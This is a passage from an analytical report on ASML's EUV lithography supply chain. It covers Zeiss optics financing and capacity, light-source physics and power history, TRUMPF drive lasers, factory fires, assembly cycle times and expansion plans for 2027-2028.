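| July 2025 | 444.0 | Interest-free, expected term of 7 or 15 years |
| November 2025 | 212.5 | Interest-free, one year |
| Total | 2,105.6 | |

ASML values the loans at €1.91 billion in its accounts, the figure Tom's Hardware uses. This is less than their face value because they are interest-free and will be repaid later. Zeiss makes no repayments on the long-term loans for the first three years. For those made since 2025, the later instalments depend on Zeiss SMT's revenue.

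ASML had also recorded €1.19 billion in advance payments to Zeiss. About €184 million of this is the difference between the loans' face value and their value in the accounts, so the actual advance payments were closer to €1.0 billion. Tom's Hardware describes the full €1.19 billion as money paid to secure deliveries of optics.

The loans probably have more to do with risk than with a shortage of money at Zeiss SMT, which made a profit of €1.3 billion in 2025 on sales of €5.0 billion. ASML's share of its dividends came to €320 million. A factory for EUV mirrors can sell only to ASML, whose demand forecasts have been much too high before. When repayments depend on revenue, ASML bears some of the cost if the orders do not come.

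The one-year loans point to a problem further down the supply chain. ASML made them to help Zeiss meet its obligations to its own suppliers. It lent €169 million in June 2025, which Zeiss repaid in November, and then another €212.5 million. ASML does not name the suppliers, but Zeiss can't finish more mirrors unless its suppliers deliver more glass, frames and electronics.

### New buildings at Oberkochen and Wetzlar

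Zeiss broke ground on its Oberkochen expansion in May 2022. According to ZEISS (2026), the project will add around 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Staff moved into the first new building in July 2026.

That building contains offices, though Tom's Hardware calls it the first completed building, which could suggest that Zeiss had begun making more mirrors there. Zeiss says the other buildings will begin operating in stages. At Wetzlar it is still building what it calls a multifunctional factory. It also added 300 square metres of clean room at Roßdorf in late 2025, but that site is for research and development.

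Zeiss SMT's long-term assets, which include its buildings and machines, grew from €1.9 billion to €3.1 billion in one year, according to ASML's 2025 accounts.

Zeiss started the project during the pandemic boom, and the AI boom had begun before the first staff moved in. If Zeiss had broken ground on another site in July 2026 and taken just as long, its first building would have opened in September 2030. Any extra optics for 2027 must therefore come from space and equipment that Zeiss already had or was building, and from using them better.

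Neither company has published how many sets of EUV optics Zeiss can make in a year, or how many more the new buildings will allow. Floor area is a poor guide to capacity because the 25,000 square metres include support areas, and Zeiss has not said how much will go to low-NA mirrors, high-NA mirrors or DUV lenses.

According to Dolphin Research's summary of ASML's April 2026 call with investors, the supply chain, including Zeiss, had already invested in enough capacity for about 90 low-NA scanners a year. The summary is second-hand, but it is the best available clue, and its figure matches the target that ASML set during the pandemic boom.

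### How optics ended the NXE:3600D

The NXE:3600D is a low-NA model that ASML still sold in 2026 alongside its faster successor, the NXE:3800E. MarketBeat (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, put the NXE:3600D's share of the year's EUV shipments at about 20 percent, which would be around 13 machines. He expected ASML to ship hardly any of them in 2027.

Dassen explained why in July, according to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The 3600D uses its own version of the Zeiss projection optics, and ASML expected to use up the last sets in 2026, though one or two machines might slip into 2027. After that, it would build only the 3800E and the newer 3800F.

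An analyst on the call had suggested that demand for the 3 nm generation was lasting longer than expected and would keep the 3600D in production. Dassen responded by discussing the optics. ASML could not build another 3600D without the right mirrors, whatever the demand, so the supply of optics had fixed its product range for 2027 before the year began. Few customers are likely to mind, since the newer models expose more wafers per hour.

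The start of 3600D production suggests how far ahead Zeiss has to work. Zeiss had delivered more than 30 sets of the new optics by 27 September 2021, according to Gräupner and colleagues, but ASML recognised sales of only 26 of the scanners in all of 2021. At least a few sets must therefore have left Zeiss more than three months before ASML could book the sale of a finished machine. Some may have gone into test machines or stock, so the usual gap is uncertain.

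### Is Zeiss the bottleneck?

The press often describes Zeiss as the limit on EUV production, as in the headline *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026). ASML supports this description in its annual report, where it writes that the number of lithography systems it can produce "is limited by the production capacity" of Zeiss SMT. ASML says it would effectively have no business if Zeiss stopped making optics for a long period.

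That statement comes from a list of risks that ASML must disclose to investors. It shows that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output, but not what the limit is or whether ASML has reached it. Zeiss can be ASML's most limiting supplier without delaying any scanners, as long as orders stay below what Zeiss can make. This was probably the case during the weak years from 2023 to 2025.

In *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, van Gerven (2026) describes two periods when Zeiss did hold up production. In the late 2010s, EUV became ready for volume manufacturing and chipmakers ordered more scanners than the available capacity allowed. Orders exceeded capacity again a few years later, during the pandemic, and at the height of that boom ASML could meet only about half of demand. The second period is weaker evidence that Zeiss was the bottleneck, because many kinds of parts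 were scarce then and the estimate covers ASML's whole capacity.

Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss SMT, answered the charge in an interview with Bloomberg in August 2026. Nieuws.nl reported that he was confident Zeiss could meet the strong demand. He said the company had expanded its headquarters at Oberkochen, was building a factory elsewhere and could expand further if necessary. Rohmund has an obvious interest in reassuring customers, and the reports of the interview give no production figures. His examples are also less convincing for the near term, because the only new Oberkochen building in use was the office block.

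ASML's changing plans are better evidence for his answer. In April 2026 it was planning at least 60 low-NA scanners for the year, and ASML (2026) announced capacity for at least 80 in 2027. By July it had raised these numbers to about 65 and 85. ASML could not responsibly have raised them unless it expected Zeiss to supply more optics at fairly short notice, so Zeiss probably had some spare capacity.

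Demand has continued to outgrow ASML's plans since Rohmund spoke. By October, customers were keen to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). With more optics, ASML could now sell more scanners, as long as it had the other parts and could assemble them.

If the figure of 90 scanners a year is right, Zeiss can support the 85 planned for 2027 with little to spare. The 110 that ASML is considering for 2028 would require about 22 percent more capacity than the 90-scanner figure, so 2028 would be a harder test of Rohmund's claim. A mirror takes six months to make, and another three months pass between delivering the optics and shipping the scanner, so Zeiss would need the extra capacity running by about autumn 2027 to supply machines due in mid-2028.

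## The light source and the other single-source parts

ASML buys about 80 percent of the materials for its machines from other companies, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Some of these suppliers, including Zeiss, have no substitute. The light source has caused the longest delays, holding up EUV for most of the 2010s. It depends on a laser that only TRUMPF builds.

### How the source makes light

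A nozzle sends out a thin jet of molten tin, which breaks up into tiny drops. About a hundred of these merge in flight to form each droplet, 20 to 30 micrometres across, as Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*. The droplets are 1.5 millimetres apart and 50,000 pass each second, so the stream travels at 75 metres a second. Each droplet must arrive within about two micrometres of its intended position.

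The gap between droplets protects each one from the explosion of the one before. Engineers at the source maker Cymer tested a stream with droplets only half a millimetre apart (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, *Advances in EUV light sources*, 2012). The explosion of one droplet deformed the next but not the one after it. A source that uses more droplets per second therefore has to make them travel faster to maintain the gap. At 100,000 a second, droplets would have to travel at 150 metres a second to stay 1.5 millimetres apart.

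The laser hits each droplet at least twice because its focused beam is about 100 micrometres wide, and much of a single pulse would miss the droplet. A weak pre-pulse flattens the droplet into a disc or spreads it into a mist, and the main pulse then heats the tin to roughly 220,000 degrees Celsius. At that temperature many tin atoms lose eight to 14 electrons, and the resulting ions emit strongly at wavelengths around 13.5 nanometres, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (Polek, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

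Spreading the tin out also lets more light escape. In dense tin, the laser heats only a thin layer, and cooler plasma around it absorbs part of the EUV light. Conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light, was about 1 percent without a pre-pulse. Better pre-pulses and better-shaped main pulses raised it above 5 percent by early 2016.

The power that reaches the scanner from the collector mirror is:

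EUV power = laser power × conversion efficiency × share collected × collector reflectivity × share that passes the gas × (1 − reserve)

The reserve is power that the source holds back to correct weak pulses and keep the dose steady. The next table applies the formula to rounded figures from the two Cymer papers.

| Step | Share kept | Power left (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light on the tin | | 20,000 |
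| Conversion to EUV | 5% | 1,000 |
| Light that hits the collector | 80% | 800 |
| Reflection by the collector | 50% | 400 |
| Passage through the gas | 75% | 300 |
| Reserve for dose control | 70% | 210 |

Fomenkov and colleagues say that 200 watts of EUV light requires more than 20 kilowatts of laser power, which agrees with this estimate. The collector reflects less than the scanner's other mirrors because much of the light strikes it at a slant.

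The gas is hydrogen, and its main job is to protect the collector. It slows the fast tin ions that would damage the coating, and it carries away heat. The plasma also splits some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas that pumps can remove. Some of it breaks down on the way out and leaves tin on another surface, so fresh hydrogen has to flow through quickly.

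In 2011, a collector could lose a tenth of its reflectivity after two billion pulses, or 11 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. By 2017, some collectors had lasted more than 100 billion pulses, or 23 days of continuous firing. The industry's goal was 30,000 hours. Scanners don't fire continuously, so a collector's life in calendar time is longer than its firing time. Collectors still wear out, so Zeiss must make them for scanners already in use as well as for new ones.

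### From 1 watt to 1,000

ASML's strategy page gives the source power for 2010, 2018 and 2022 and for the 1,000-watt demonstration. The 2017 figure comes from Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017), and the 2026 figure from van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026). The remaining figures come from Fomenkov and colleagues.

| Date | EUV power (watts) | Status |
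|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | First prototype scanner |
| 2011 | 10 | At customers' sites |
| 2013 | 50 | Development source |
| 2014 | over 40 | First NXE:3300 scanners, later raised to 80 and then 100 |
| Early 2016 | 210 | One-hour test |
| July 2017 | 250 | Announced by ASML |
| 2018 | 250 | Volume production |
| 2022 | 500 | Prototype |
| April 2025 | 1,000 | Demonstration |
| February 2026 | 600 | Strongest source in industrial use, on high-NA scanners |

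Power roughly doubled every year between 2010 and 2018. From 2018 to 2026 it grew by about 12 percent a year.

Most of the early gain came from converting laser power into extreme-ultraviolet light more efficiently. The 10-watt sources delivered about 8 kilowatts of laser power to the tin and converted 0.8 percent of it. By 2016 the laser power had grown about two and a half times and the conversion efficiency about six times, which together account for a factor of 16 in the total 21-fold gain. ASML could order a bigger laser, but it could not predict when it would understand the plasma, which helps explain why its forecasts were so poor.

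ASML raised the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second for the 1,000-watt demonstration. It also used stronger laser pulses and shaped the droplets more carefully before the main pulse. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports 300,000 laser shots a second in its title, or three per droplet. If the 600-watt source runs at 60,000 droplets a second, both sources produce 10 millijoules of EUV light per droplet, so the higher droplet rate accounts for the whole increase in power.

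The demonstration took place in San Diego in 2025 but became widely known only in February 2026. A spokesperson told van Gerven that nothing now stood in the way of turning it into a product. ASML was more cautious with heise online, calling it a research milestone and adding that the rest of the scanner must also withstand the extra power and move masks faster. Its target date for a commercial product is 2030. Going from a 210-watt test to 250 watts in production took about two years, and going from a 500-watt prototype to 600 watts in industrial use took no more than four, so five years seems realistic for this step.

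### How missing watts delayed EUV

The analyst G. Dan Hutcheson told IEEE Spectrum (2011) that chipmakers had once expected EUV to enter production as early as 2005, and that the source makers had so far missed every schedule. In July 2011, ASML and its two source suppliers promised nearly 100 watts by about the end of that year, enough for 60 wafers per hour. In October 2012, customers' machines were still running at no more than 11 watts and seven wafers per hour, according to ASML (2012). Sources at customers' sites did not reach 100 watts until after mid-2014, about three years late.

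The 250-watt target slipped further. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* reported in 2016 that ASML had at one point expected to reach 250 watts in 2013. ASML did not announce that it had done so until July 2017. Its forecasts had become more accurate by 2016, when it promised early in the year to reach 250 watts by December and missed that date by about half a year.

Laboratory results overstated the sources' power. Cymer produced about 160 watts in 2012, but only in short bursts that filled 3 percent of the time, for an average of about 5 watts. The sources also broke down or needed servicing too often. In 2012 they were available about 70 percent of the time, partly because a droplet generator held only enough tin for a week.

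The rest of the scanner was ready much earlier than the light source. ASML's chief scientist, Bill Arnold, said in 2011 that all the parts already moved fast enough and that only the light was lacking. Masks and resists also needed work, but the research institute Imec said in 2016 that rising source power had encouraged progress on both. The source was therefore probably the main cause of the delay.

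The delay kept ASML's output low. In October 2012 the company planned to deliver 11 NXE:3300B scanners in 2013 and expected orders for another eight to 12 for production use in 2014, a total of 19 to 23 in about two years. By the end of 2016 it had delivered only about 20 EUV scanners of all models, including the half-dozen NXE:3100s that came before this plan.

### Why ASML bought Cymer

Cymer, based in San Diego, supplied the sources for five of the first six NXE:3100s. Xtreme Technologies of Germany supplied the sixth, which used a laser to vaporise tin from spinning wheels and then passed a large electric current through the vapour. Farrar and colleagues argued that this design would have heat problems at high power. They worked for Cymer, but ASML also settled on Cymer's method.

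According to *EUV sources*, an article on Optics.org, ASML had underestimated how hard the light source would be to develop and took a more active part in the work from early 2011. In October 2012 it agreed to buy Cymer for €1.95 billion, 61 percent above Cymer's recent average share price. ASML said a single company could develop EUV faster and at less risk, with a simpler supply chain. Cymer also gained access to ASML's money. The deal closed on 30 May 2013 (ASML, 2013).

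The light sources remained behind schedule after ASML bought Cymer. ASML had specified 105 watts for chip production in 2014, but the first NXE:3300 sources produced a little over 40 watts in the middle of that year. Power still grew about fivefold between the purchase and the 250-watt announcement four years later. Some of that progress would have come without the purchase, because Cymer had shown early results with the pre-pulse in 2011, before ASML owned it.

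### TRUMPF's drive lasers

TRUMPF, a family-owned German machine maker, builds the drive laser at Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. Cymer approached the company in 2005, and Peter Leibinger, who then ran the laser business, gave the project a 5 percent chance of commercial success, according to *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026). TRUMPF had invested about €250 million by 2017. A competitor would have to repeat much of that work for a single customer.

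The laser begins with pulses of a few watts from two small seed lasers. A preamplifier raises them to about 100 watts, and four large amplifiers filled with carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium bring the average power to 40 kilowatts. Some of the light bounces off the tin back into the laser. The amplifiers would strengthen it again, wasting energy meant for the next pulse, so TRUMPF developed an isolation module to block it. This roughly doubled the EUV light from each shot. The beam passes through windows made by the American company II-VI from synthetic diamond, which absorbs little of the light and conducts heat well.

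Replacing this laser with a more common type would be difficult. In Cymer's tests on flat tin targets, carbon dioxide lasers converted 4 to 5 percent of their energy into EUV light, compared with 2 to 2.5 percent for solid-state lasers with a wavelength of about one micrometre. Polek and colleagues point out that solid-state lasers are smaller and use electricity more efficiently, and that in theory wavelengths of 2 to 4 micrometres are better than the 10.6 micrometres of carbon dioxide lasers. In their experiment, spreading the tin with a first pulse increased the usable light by up to 35 percent. However, they fired single shots at pieces of foil and took only two measurements for each data point, whereas a production light source hits 60,000 droplets a second.

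Each scanner needs one drive laser, which takes about ten weeks to assemble. At any time, TRUMPF would have about 12 or 13 lasers in assembly for 65 scanners a year, 16 for 85, and 21 for 110. Adding four assembly places for 2027 is a much smaller task than finding room for dozens more half-finished mirrors, although TRUMPF's own suppliers also need time.

TRUMPF (2025) announced in October that it had successfully tested a more powerful laser for ASML's next generation of scanners. Series production began in 2026, according to Frontier | Winston. The laser weighs more than 20 tons and has over 450,000 parts, Defense and Munitions reports. Output can fall while workers learn to build a new model, so the change comes at an awkward time. TRUMPF opened no new EUV factory in 2025 or 2026 that would give a clear measure of its capacity.

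TRUMPF's EUV sales were €724 million in the year to June 2025, and Modern Metals reports noticeable growth in the following year. The rest of the group was doing badly. The group's operating profit fell from €501 million to €59 million in the year to June 2025, and its workforce shrank from 19,000 in mid-2024 to about 17,000 in mid-2026. The lower profit leaves less money for expansion, but the downturn may also have freed some skilled workers and factory space for the lasers.

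### Stages, frames and clamps

ASML makes the mask stage at its site in Wilton, Connecticut. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, places the factory in Wilmington. He also says the mask and wafer stages both accelerate at about nine g. They can't both do so in the direction of the sweep, because a low-NA wafer stage moves at only a quarter of the mask stage's speed in that direction.

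The wafer stage comes from Europe. According to Tom's Hardware, the low-NA NXE:3800E and the high-NA scanners share a lower module, which includes the wafer handler and the faster stage mechanics. ASML can therefore build one module for both types and use it in whichever scanner is ready, but a shortage of these modules would delay both.

VDL, a family-owned Dutch group based in Eindhoven, builds wafer handlers and large vacuum frames for ASML. These are hard to make, but VDL uses machining and assembly methods common to other precision engineering companies. A second supplier would probably need a year or two to qualify, compared with the decade TRUMPF spent on its laser.

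ASML Berlin, which ASML bought in 2020 as Berliner Glas, makes the wafer tables and clamps that hold wafers flat during exposure, and parts that hold the mask. The clamps combine ceramics and glass with a surface so flat that few outside companies could quickly take over making them.

Few public figures exist for the capacity of these factories, so the best evidence is indirect. In early 2026, Patel said that the makers of the source, stages and optics had not tried to expand on a large scale. He expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade, even with aggressive expansion. Later that year, ASML was considering 110 for 2028. ASML may not reach that number, but it evidently thinks its suppliers can grow faster than Patel expected.

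### Two fires

On 1 December 2018, a fire at a Prodrive Technologies factory in Son, near Eindhoven, destroyed stock and production lines. Prodrive made electronic modules for ASML's machines. ASML expected no effect on deliveries for the rest of 2018 but warned of delays in early 2019. In January it estimated that the fire would reduce first-quarter sales by about €300 million, most of which it expected to recover in the second quarter. It forecast first-quarter sales of €2.1 billion, so the expected reduction was about an eighth of what it would otherwise have sold.

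The December 2018 fire mainly caused a delay. First-quarter sales in 2019 were €2.2 billion, slightly above the forecast, and annual sales rose from €10.9 billion in 2018 to €11.8 billion in 2019. ASML planned to ship 30 EUV scanners in 2019 but recognised sales of about 26. The introduction of a new model at the time probably explains this shortfall better than the fire does.

The second fire broke out at ASML Berlin on the night of 2 January 2022. It burned about 200 square metres of a 32,000-square-metre site, but part of the damage was in the area that made wafer clamps for EUV scanners. Production of DUV parts restarted within days. ASML took longer to plan the recovery of clamp production, and later in January told investors that it expected no significant effect on the year's output. It shipped 54 EUV scanners in 2022, one fewer than it had planned in the middle of the year.

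Losing the supply of a single-source part does not always stop production. ASML and its suppliers limited the damage from both fires because they had finished parts in stock and could repair equipment or move work elsewhere before the stock ran out. The fires are good evidence that ASML can survive a few weeks without one supplier's production line, but not that it could survive the loss of a whole factory. The Berlin fire damaged less than 1 percent of the site, and electronic modules are easier to make in another building than EUV mirrors are.

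Stocks also run out sooner when output is higher. Ten spare parts would have lasted 29 weeks in 2018, when ASML sold about 18 EUV scanners. At 85 scanners a year, they would last six weeks.

### Output follows the slowest part

ASML can't ship a scanner with a missing laser or stage. Over a year, its output can be no higher than the supply of the scarcest part allows:

scanners per year ≤ smallest value, across all parts, of (parts made + parts in stock − spares for customers) / parts per scanner

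If suppliers could provide lasers for 100 scanners, optics for 90 and mask stages for 80, ASML could build only 80. More lasers would not raise output, and enough mask stages for 100 would raise it only to 90, because the optics would then run short. A part can limit output whatever its price. Dividing TRUMPF's EUV sales by the 48 scanners of 2025 gives about €15 million per laser, probably an overestimate because those sales include service, yet a missing laser would hold up a machine worth around €240 million.

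The number of parts also makes delays more likely. If a scanner needed 20 critical parts and each had a 98 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all 20 arriving on time would be only 67 percent (0.98²⁰). In 2013, some source components arrived five to six weeks late, and ASML could book the sale of only one of three EUV scanners that year.

Keeping stocks of parts is ASML's simplest protection against shortages, but it ties up money, and the parts can become obsolete when a model changes. Repairing used parts also helps, because putting a repaired part in a customer's scanner leaves a new one for the next machine. ASML says it is doing more of these repairs near its customers' factories.

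ASML has also bought some suppliers, including Cymer and Berliner Glas. Ownership lets it pay for capacity that an independent company might consider too risky, but it doesn't create a second source. ASML instead gave TRUMPF responsibility for designing the complete drive laser, because a large ASML team had been working mainly on connecting TRUMPF's modules. ASML owns only a minority stake in Zeiss and lends it money for expansion.

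Early orders cost less than any of these if ASML places them only for the slowest parts. If Zeiss has to start the optics nine months before a scanner ships, a laser that must arrive at the same time has to be started only about five months before, so ASML can order the optics first and the laser four months later. If demand falls in the meantime, ASML can use the mirrors in later scanners, provided that it hasn't changed the optical design.

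## Assembly, testing and the decision to expand

ASML assembles and tests each scanner in a cabin, a clean-room bay that holds one machine at a time. Output therefore depends on the number of cabins and how many weeks each scanner spends in one, as well as on the supply of mirrors, lasers, stages and frames. ASML can free up cabins faster than Zeiss can make more mirrors. How much ASML expands depends on how many scanners it expects to sell, and it has badly misjudged sales before.

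### From modules to a working scanner

ASML and its suppliers build and test several large modules for each scanner at different sites. ASML's technicians in Veldhoven then bring the modules together in a cabin. They fit the stages, optics and light source into the frames, connect the power, cooling water, gases and electronics, and pump out the air. After checking for leaks, they switch on the light and begin aligning the machine.

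Modules that pass their own tests can still fail together. According to Patel, the layers of a chip must line up to within about three nanometres, so most of the scanner's moving parts must be accurate to less than one. Independent errors combine like this:

combined error = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + …)

Nine independent errors of one nanometre each combine to about three nanometres, which would use up the whole allowance. Vibration or heat from one module can also disturb another. Engineers therefore expose test wafers, measure the patterns, adjust the machine and repeat. They also run the machine for long periods to check that it maintains its speed.

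The finished scanner is too big to move in one piece, so ASML takes it apart, packs the modules and flies them to the customer. A low-NA scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and is usually said to fill 40 freight containers, carried by 20 trucks and three Boeing 747s. At the fab, an ASML team rebuilds the machine, realigns it and repeats many of the tests, because the move upsets the earlier adjustments. Patel says the whole process takes many months.

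Installation needs its own specialists, and more of them as output rises. If rebuilding and retesting a scanner took four months, ASML's teams would be handling about 22 installations at a time at 65 deliveries a year, 28 at 85, and 37 at 110. ASML said in July 2026 that it was expanding its teams along with its output.

### How many scanners the cabins can produce

Cycle time is the number of weeks between starting to build a scanner in the clean room and shipping it. In July 2026 Dassen said it had been about 22 weeks a few quarters earlier and that ASML was aiming for 15 to 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The number of scanners that ASML can finish in a year is:

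machines per year = cabins × 52 / cycle time in weeks

At 22 weeks per machine, building 65 machines a year would occupy 65 × 22 / 52 = 27.5 cabins. At 15.5 weeks, the same cabins could turn out 27.5 × 52 / 15.5 = 92 machines a year. Cutting the time by 30 percent raises output by 42 percent, so the gain is larger than the "30% faster" in the headline.

The figure of 27.5 cabins is calculated rather than an actual count, and 92 machines a year is an upper bound. ASML had already begun to shorten the cycle when Dassen spoke, so the 2026 figure of 65 machines may already include part of the saving. If the cycle averaged 19 weeks in 2026, those machines occupied about 24 cabins, which could produce only about 80 machines a year at 15.5 weeks each.

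The table shows how many cabins ASML would need for each level of output.

| Cycle time | Cabins for 65 a year | Cabins for 85 a year | Cabins for 110 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weeks | 27.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| 19 weeks | 23.8 | 31.1 | 40.2 |
| 15.5 weeks | 19.4 | 25.3 | 32.8 |
| 13 weeks | 16.3 | 21.3 | 27.5 |

With 27.5 cabins and a 15.5-week cycle, ASML could build 85 scanners a year but not 110. To build 110, it would need about five more cabins or a 13-week cycle. The calculation leaves out high-NA scanners, which also take up clean-room space.

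A shorter cycle ties up less money in unfinished machines. At 65 scanners a year, saving 6.5 weeks on each means about eight fewer under construction at any time. ASML's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the products, was 54 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If EUV scanners have the same margin, one that sells for €240 million costs about €110 million to make, and having eight fewer under construction would free at most €0.9 billion.

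Customers will notice less of a difference. The lead time for an EUV scanner, from order to delivery, is more than a year, and the machine spends less than half of that in a cabin. The rest is spent making parts and waiting in the queue. Cutting assembly by six or seven weeks shortens the lead time by the same amount, unless the extra output also shortens the queue.

### Where the saved weeks come from

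ASML is shortening its tests, working with suppliers to remove delays in delivering parts, and returning to production the cabins that its researchers had been using. The first two changes reduce the cycle time, while the third raises output by increasing the number of cabins available for production.

Dassen told reporters that ASML could test less without lowering quality and that customers were open to it. The claim is plausible because ASML repeats many tests after the scanner reaches the fab. As engineers build more machines of one model, they also learn which tests almost never find a fault. ASML had already worked this way for its fast shipments in 2022.

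Factory tests are still useful, because a fault is easier to fix in Veldhoven, where the designers and spare parts are close by. A fault that appears only in Taiwan or South Korea may hold up a customer's production line while engineers and parts travel to it. Whether a test is worth a week depends on how much ASML needs the cabin. At the prices and margin used above, a scanner earns a gross profit of around €130 million. If cabins are what limits output, each week in one is worth about €8 million (130 / 15.5). A one-week test is then worthwhile only if it saves more than €8 million per machine on average. In a slump, when cabins stand empty, the same test costs little more than the engineers' time. ASML therefore has good reason to test less in a boom, even if the scanner has not changed.

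Late parts waste cabin time. If a stage arrives two weeks late and the technicians can't work around the gap, a 16-week build takes 18 weeks, and the cabin produces 11 percent fewer scanners a year. Suppliers can deliver earlier only by starting earlier or working faster. ASML can also do more assembly on the modules before they enter the cabin, in places where space is less scarce.

ASML's engineers need complete scanners to develop and test improvements, so taking cabins from research may delay future models and upgrades. Reclaimed cabins are therefore better suited to a few busy years than to permanent growth.

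These measures help only if there are enough parts. The cabins might produce 92 scanners a year, close to the 90 or so for which the supply chain has reportedly invested. To make more than that, ASML would have to expand assembly and the supply of optics together.

### The plan for 2027 and 2028

In July 2026 ASML said it was planning to increase its low-NA capacity by 30 percent in 2027, from about 65 scanners in 2026, and was "investigating" another 30 percent increase for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

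The 2028 number has since become a minimum. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reported in September that JPMorgan analysts who had met Dassen said ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028. Evertiq reports that in October ASML confirmed it wanted to go beyond the second 30 percent increase but did not give a new figure.

| When ASML gave the plan | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
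|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | at least 60 | at least 80, if demand supports it | no figure |
| July 2026 | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| October 2026 | no new figure | no new figure | above 110, under study |

The step to 85 is smaller than it looks, because ASML has to be working at nearly that pace by the end of 2026. It delivered 16 EUV scanners in the first quarter, and its second-quarter EUV sales of €3.8 billion included one high-NA machine and probably about 15 low-NA ones. To reach 70 for the year, it would need to deliver about 38 in the second half, a rate of 76 a year. About 90 deliveries in 2027, including a few high-NA scanners, would be only 18 percent above that rate.

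Some evidence suggests that ASML's output was rising during the year. It sold 67 new lithography systems of all types in the first quarter, 86 in the second and 113 in the third. Most of these were not EUV scanners, and sales don't always fall in the same quarter as production. However, ASML had also said in April that it was raising its production rate every quarter.

ASML expects to make all the planned scanners in its existing buildings. When an analyst asked in July whether making 110 scanners would require a new clean room, Fouquet said both 30 percent increases relied on better use of existing space. He said ASML was also keeping enough flexibility to supply high-NA scanners. According to the summary in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML will have to improve its factories and processes further if customers raise their demand again.

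ASML also wants to increase output of immersion DUV scanners by 30 percent in each of the two years, from about 130 to 169 and then 220. This expansion will compete with EUV production for staff, and perhaps for space.

### The Eindhoven campus

ASML started building a second industrial campus in September 2026, at Brainport Industries Campus North in Eindhoven. The campus will eventually cover about 350,000 square metres and hold up to 20,000 workplaces. The first phase is due in 2029 and will have space for at least 3,000 employees, according to Evertiq's *ASML breaks ground on new Eindhoven campus* (2026).

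The campus will add nothing to output in 2028 and probably not much in 2029, since ASML must fit out the buildings and train staff. Most of the first employees will come from existing ASML sites, according to Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026). Their move could still raise output by freeing space in Veldhoven for more cabins.

The first phase will include what ASML calls a flow factory, which borrows methods from car and aircraft makers to produce modules faster. In a cabin, the scanner stays in one place, and different teams come to it with their tools. In flow production, the product moves through a series of stations, and each team repeats one part of the work. The slowest station sets the pace:

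time between finished modules = time at the slowest station

Suppose a module needs 20 days of work. Four teams that each build whole modules would finish one every five days on average. Four stations that each do five days of the work would also finish one every five days. Dividing the work therefore raises output only if the teams work faster, because each gets better at a smaller task and needs only one set of tools. If one station takes eight days, the line finishes a module only every eight days and the other teams wait. Flow production suits a design that rarely changes and sells in large numbers. It made less sense for EUV when ASML was building 20 scanners a year and redesigning them often.

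In January 2026, eight months before construction began, ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands. The cuts were probably mainly outside the factory, so they need not conflict with the expansion. In the second quarter, ASML recorded the cost of what it calls a technology and IT transformation, mostly as research and development expenses.

### The 90-scanner plan of 2022

ASML's previous big expansion plan dates from the pandemic boom. In November 2022 it told investors it wanted annual capacity for 90 low-NA EUV scanners and 600 DUV scanners by 2025 or 2026, and 20 high-NA scanners by 2027 or 2028.

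SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes the forecasts behind this plan. ASML expected world chip sales to grow by about 9 percent a year from 2020, to more than $700 billion in 2025 and about $1.1 trillion in 2030. Every year, chipmakers would have to add capacity for another 780,000 wafers a month. About a fifth of that, 150,000 wafers, would be added because governments want chip factories at home. Several small fabs in different countries need more machines than one large fab to produce the same output, because they use them less efficiently.

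SemiAnalysis doubted that ASML could ship so many scanners "or that the demand is even there". It pointed out that TSMC was already having trouble filling its 7 nm lines, and predicted that the shortage of lithography machines would end in 2023. ASML expected the shortage to protect it from most of the downturn. SemiAnalysis was right, as ASML's EUV shipments fell in 2023 and its 2025 sales of low-NA scanners were only about half its planned capacity.

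Demand for scanners can collapse even when demand for chips falls only a little, because chipmakers buy most of their scanners to add capacity:

new scanners needed = scanners already installed × growth in capacity wanted

If chipmakers own 300 EUV scanners and want 20 percent more capacity, they need 60 new ones. If they want only 10 percent more, they need 30, so ASML's sales halve although the chip industry is still growing. This calculation ignores replacements, faster machines and changes in the number of EUV layers. Chipmakers with idle machines, as many had in 2023, can also increase production for a while without buying anything.

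The chip market also grew differently than ASML had expected. World chip sales did pass $700 billion in 2025, but much of the growth came from AI processors and memory, which bring in far more money per wafer than phone or PC chips. Chipmakers could therefore earn the extra revenue with relatively few extra wafers. In October 2024 ASML also blamed slow progress at some logic customers, which were postponing new fabs.

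ASML may have been more wrong about when its market would grow than about how large it would get. In 2022 it forecast sales of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, but by October 2026 it expected €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026. Higher prices explain part of the early growth, since ASML will reach the bottom of the 2030 range with only about 65 low-NA scanners.

ASML can raise output by 30 percent in 2027 without a new clean room partly because it and its suppliers had invested to prepare for 90 scanners under the 2022 plan, and ASML then sold far fewer. If it had cut the plan to match 2023 demand, it would probably have had to start building in 2025 or 2026 to reach the same output.

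### How ASML chooses a number

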